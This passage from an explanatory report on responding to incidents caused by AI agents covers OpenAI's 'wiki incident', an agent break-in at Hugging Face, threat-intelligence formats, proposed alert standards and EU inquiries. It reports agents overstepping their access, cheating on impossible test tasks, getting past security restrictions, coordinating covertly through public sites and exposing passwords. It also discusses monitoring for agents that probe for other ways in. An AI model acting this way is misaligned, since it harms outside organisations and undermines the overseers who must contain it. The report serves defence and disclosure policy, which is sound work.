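Other descriptions of the wiki activity fall between these positions. Willison calls it an "accidental cyberattack", while tbreak reports that OpenAI disputed its description as a hacking attempt. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI now calls it the "wiki incident" and plans a framework for reporting misaligned model behaviour. TechSpot reports that Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the wiki posts, told reporters it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this". Her statement is about the company's intent, not what the agents were trying to do.

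#### What each view changes

If a team regards the agents as not malicious, it will look for the conditions that led them to cause harm. In the Hugging Face case, METR reports that the test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the intended way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Removing such tasks, or giving agents an approved way to report them, might therefore prevent some incidents, but neither measure would stop a spy agency.

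Responders may wrongly dismiss an incident as not serious because it isn't malicious. In June, OpenAI's responders traced a suspicious scan to a test and let the run continue, but knowing where the agents came from did not make them safe.

A team that regards agents as possible threat actors will include its own agents in its threat model, the list of attackers and methods it plans to defend against. Irregular advises companies to watch for agents that push against restrictions and to define points at which an agent must stop, such as when a security control blocks it. These precautions do not depend on the agent's motive, so they could also limit the damage from a hijacked agent. But ordinary agents routinely run into access errors, and Irregular has not published a false positive rate for this kind of monitoring. A more useful rule would ignore a single denied request and raise an alert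 when an agent looks for another way in.

If a warning uses the term "threat actor", another organisation that receives it may look for a hostile group with its own servers and long-term aims, and pay too little attention to the developer that launched the agents and can stop them. An August newsletter from Cisco Talos discusses how such descriptions influence the response. Treating escaped agents as naughty children suggests better guardrails, while treating them as escaped guard dogs suggests strict regulation. The newsletter's author prefers to see their release as a failure of engineering and foresight, similar to an industrial accident, which keeps responsibility with the developer.

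Irregular's approach is safer for containment, because a target has to replace stolen credentials whatever the agents were trying to do. The agents' purpose matters a great deal in the investigation that follows, because it helps the target decide whether to ask the police to look for a person or ask a developer to stop a run.

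## Sharing intelligence about agent activity

The target of an attack and the operator of the agents can combine their evidence only if one of them shares something specific, such as an address or an account name. Hugging Face's first public report on the July 2026 break-in contained neither.

A report that others can act on describes what the agents did, when, and which resources they used or damaged. It lists indicators with expiry dates, because an attacker may soon abandon an address and an innocent customer may then rent it. It also names the techniques in a shared vocabulary and gives a confidence level for each conclusion. Finally, it lists what the sender doesn't know, such as how the agents reached a site, because another company may have the missing log.

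### STIX and ATLAS

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for threat reports that security software can read. Version 2.1 breaks a report into linked objects. An "observed data" object records what someone saw and the first and last times they saw it. An "indicator" contains a pattern to search for and the dates when the pattern is valid. Other objects describe techniques and threat actors. The sender can also attach a confidence score from 0 to 100.

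A sender can name techniques using ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and companion to ATT&CK. ATLAS entries can be written as STIX objects, as dogesec shows in a guide for analysts. In February, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, the program behind many Moltbook agents, and looked for techniques that many of the attacks depended on. Blocking one of these techniques would disrupt several attacks at once.

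ATLAS covers hijacked agents and attackers' own agents fairly well. Its July 2026 release (MITRE, 2026) has entries for poisoning an agent's tools, sending commands through a victim's agent, and launching a new agent inside a victim's network. According to the last entry, an attacker who launches a new agent gives up some control.

Groups of agents without a human adversary are a poor fit. All 16 tactic descriptions in that release begin with "The adversary is". ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique, and MITRE defines the highest rating, "Realized", as use by a threat actor in a real incident. A technique seen only in an accident like OpenAI's would qualify only if MITRE counted the agents themselves as threat actors. The October additions to ATT&CK include an AI-assisted campaign against the Mexican government, according to MITRE, but that campaign also had people behind it.

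### A record of an unplanned channel

The record below shows what the team at the hypothetical company knew at 04:00. The company's coding agents had begun sharing files through a public website, and some had since moved to a second site and exposed a password.

| Part of the report | Entry | STIX 2.1 object or field | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 40 agents uploaded test results; 31 downloaded another agent's file and skipped the matching work | Observed data | Partial: holds files and connections, but not their effect on the agents |
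| Time window | 01:40–03:50 UTC | First and last observed | Good |
| Affected resources | Two text-sharing sites; the company's code repository | Infrastructure | Good |
| Indicator | Compressed files with names beginning "unit-results-"; expires after 14 days | Indicator | Good |
| Technique | Using a public site as an unplanned channel | Attack pattern | Poor: assumes an adversary |
| Source | The company's own agents, which nobody told to share files | Threat actor | Poor: assumes malicious intent |
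| Confidence | High that the agents influenced one another; moderate that no person intended the leak | Confidence score | Partial: each conclusion needs its own object |
| Unknown | What led the first agent to the site; whether an outsider copied the password | Note | Poor: free text that software can't easily act on |

The sender could leave out the threat actor, but recipients would not know whether that meant "no attacker" or "attacker unknown", which lead to very different investigations. STIX allows custom fields, so the sender could add one for the company that operated the agents and another for whether anyone intended the harm. Other organisations' software would ignore those fields until enough organisations agreed on a common version.

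### The proposed alert standard

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called for a common standard for public alerts about agent attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues found that existing alerts rarely include specific indicators and often name a product, such as Claude Code, without the model version. Companies also publish figures for how much of an attack agents carried out, but don't define what the figures measure. Some alerts come late. For example, Anthropic published its report on the GTG-1002 campaign about two months after detecting it.

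Under the proposed standard, an alert would identify the exact model, the software that coordinated the agents, any swarm or hijacked agents, and the degree of automation. Each alert would have one version for people and another for machines. Techniques and tools would have the highest priority, and file hashes and addresses the lowest. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that 79% of the attacks detected in 2025 used no malware, which leaves few files to match. They also want alerts to include "indicators of behaviour", chains of actions that are suspicious together even if each is ordinary. Methods for defining these indicators are still at an early stage.

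These priorities make sense for recognising a new attack, but not for discovering that two companies are investigating the same one. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records through easily replaced details such as a hostname. A list of techniques would have matched many unrelated break-ins. Alerts should therefore include details like hostnames, even if they will be useless within a week.

The institute wants an industry group to write the standard quickly. Its first choice is the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the Model Context Protocol. The Frontier Model Forum is another option, but it has few members, all of them American. Standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could take over later. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that companies may ignore the standard or adopt only parts of it.

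### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

The institute's second proposal, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), is meant to find attacks that no single company can see, since someone has to understand an attack before publishing an alert about it. Its members would come from many countries and would be AI developers (including smaller ones), cloud companies and other providers of services to agents. National response teams and existing information-sharing centres would not be members, but would supply indicators and pass on warnings.

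In one version of the proposal, data would flow as follows:

1. Sensors where customers' software connects to a member's service look for signs of agent activity, such as unusual chains of tool calls.
2. The sensors send records to the exchange in near real time.
3. The exchange links records from different members, using agent identifiers where they exist and patterns of behaviour where they don't.
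4. It warns the companies affected, which can close accounts or shut down servers.

The institutional model for sharing intelligence about agent activity is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share information about scams. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the recipient. The sensors are modelled on CRISP, a programme in which electricity companies automatically send network data to a central team of analysts. CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market.

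Both examples show that competing companies will share data at scale, but agent data is more sensitive because it may include a customer's conversation or the model's reasoning, whereas a scam signal may be only a web address. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest analysing data where it is stored or while it is encrypted, and want research into the minimum that members would need to share. If tool names and times were enough, many of the privacy objections would no longer apply.

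Competition law, data protection law and rules that keep data inside a country could delay the exchange. Companies may also fear exposing trade secrets, and anyone who broke into the exchange could learn what its members can detect. A larger exchange would collect more information, but members share more freely in a small group they trust, so the institute suggests an inner tier of the most important companies. Even a large exchange would have little information about an attacker who ran a downloaded model on private hardware. The proposal also limits the exchange to malicious agents, so it is unclear whether a report about DseWiki would have belonged there.

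### What the United States has built

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with two other federal offices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described its status as an "ongoing policy dialogue". Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) also reports that he knew of no completion date.

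An organisation separate from the government's centre has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, when EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced its opening in Florida.

People also disagree about whether to create a new centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's sharing centre (IT-ISAC), argues for using existing centres. These already have members and procedures, but most serve a single industry, while an agent campaign may cross several. In July, Hersman (2026) argued for a dedicated AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think an AI-ISAC could become the basis for their exchange, but worry that companies would hesitate to send chat logs to a government body.

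The United States has made more progress on sharing information about software flaws. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about vulnerabilities found by AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. A government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle checks vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and helps distribute fixes, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle could help a company fix a program that agents had exploited, but it isn't designed to record how a group of agents behaved.

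Companies may also lose legal protection for sharing. A 2015 law that shields them when they exchange information about digital threats was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Trump's AI task force was also discussing national standards for AI developers' incident reports. A new federal council for critical infrastructure lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

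### The dispute over the wiki

The public learned about the agents on DseWiki from volunteers. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE. Nolan writes that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than the allegation. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer.

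OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed similar cases and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define one. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* takes this argument seriously, because a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any category in the European reporting rules. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack without an industry standard, so the lack of one does not fully explain its silence about the wiki.

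On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six incident reports. Any employee can now flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

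The Hugging Face attack would have been on the reporting track without a deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). That track is meant particularly for cases involving other organisations, where outsiders most need an early warning. A separate deadline for a short first notice would provide that warning without rushing the full investigation.

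Two of the six reports describe agents sharing information through unplanned channels. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes models using a software repository as a message board. In the other case, agents that were supposed to complete a workbook using only local files had trouble sharing them, so one uploaded files to the public internet and sent the others a link. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this to April 2026, five months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

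Outside investigators also depend on a company's cooperation. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms of the METR and Redwood Research investigation and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, argues that groups that need continued access have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. As of September, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and critics wanted mandatory reporting.

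### The European inquiries

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to Nolan, they have 15 days to do so, or two days for the most severe incidents. The reports go to authorities, not the public. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received one about the wiki, but would not say when.

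The Commission is also examining the Hugging Face attack and three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude during security tests. On 31 July officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about these incidents before the public knew (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

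As of 4 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

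The Act exempts some research, so the main legal question is whether it covers models that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Under the official's interpretation, the Act would more clearly cover a break-in at a European company than a test that went wrong entirely inside a developer's own network.

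### Errors in incident databases

Public databases could help analysts find similar cases, but only if the entries are accurate. In early September, the OECD's AI incident monitor had at least three entries covering the wiki, each with a summary labelled as AI-generated. The agents were active between May and July 2026.

| Entry | Date in the summary | Scale | Affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* | Spring 2024 | Over 15,000 edits | General public |
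| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* | From May 2023 | Over 15,000 edits | General public |
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* | None | Over 18,000 messages | Business |

The third entry also includes a separate incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who counted entries would therefore find three incidents instead of two, and might conclude that agents had been taking over websites since 2023. The model that wrote the summaries may have supplied the wrong year because the news stories gave only a month. Each page warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a program that downloads the data could easily omit the warning.

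A person should check the date, place and number of incidents before including an entry in any statistics. The database should give each event a single identifier, link to the original evidence and record corrections. Machine-written summaries would still be useful for finding news reports quickly.

Databases also need a clear rule for what to include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused harm or could have. This definition would cover many unplanned channels that a database of confirmed damage would miss. It would also let in more minor cases, so a count of incidents would be a poor measure of risk unless each entry recorded its severity.

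### What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing a report of an incident can help uncover more of it. The DseWiki report led volunteers to other sites within days, and Hugging Face's disclosure prompted OpenAI to get in touch. But agents' records may contain customers' files, working passwords and a developer's trade secrets. A detailed description of how agents got past a restriction could also help attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that hostile agents may read alerts and change their methods.

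These risks usually justify removing details from a report rather than delaying all of it. The company could immediately send affected organisations the credentials they need to replace and the addresses they should search for. Within days, it could tell the public which model was involved, when the incident happened, what kinds of systems it affected and what remains unknown. It could publish a technical account once the affected organisations had fixed the weaknesses. Regulators could see trade secrets in confidence, though outsiders could not then check the regulators' conclusions.

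Companies can also compare some details without revealing them. For example, two companies can compare hashes of stolen credentials to find out whether they hold the same one. This is safe for a long random key, because nobody can guess the key from its hash. Hashing does not protect an IPv4 address, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer can quickly hash them all. To compare addresses, companies would need a more elaborate method of private matching or an intermediary they both trust.
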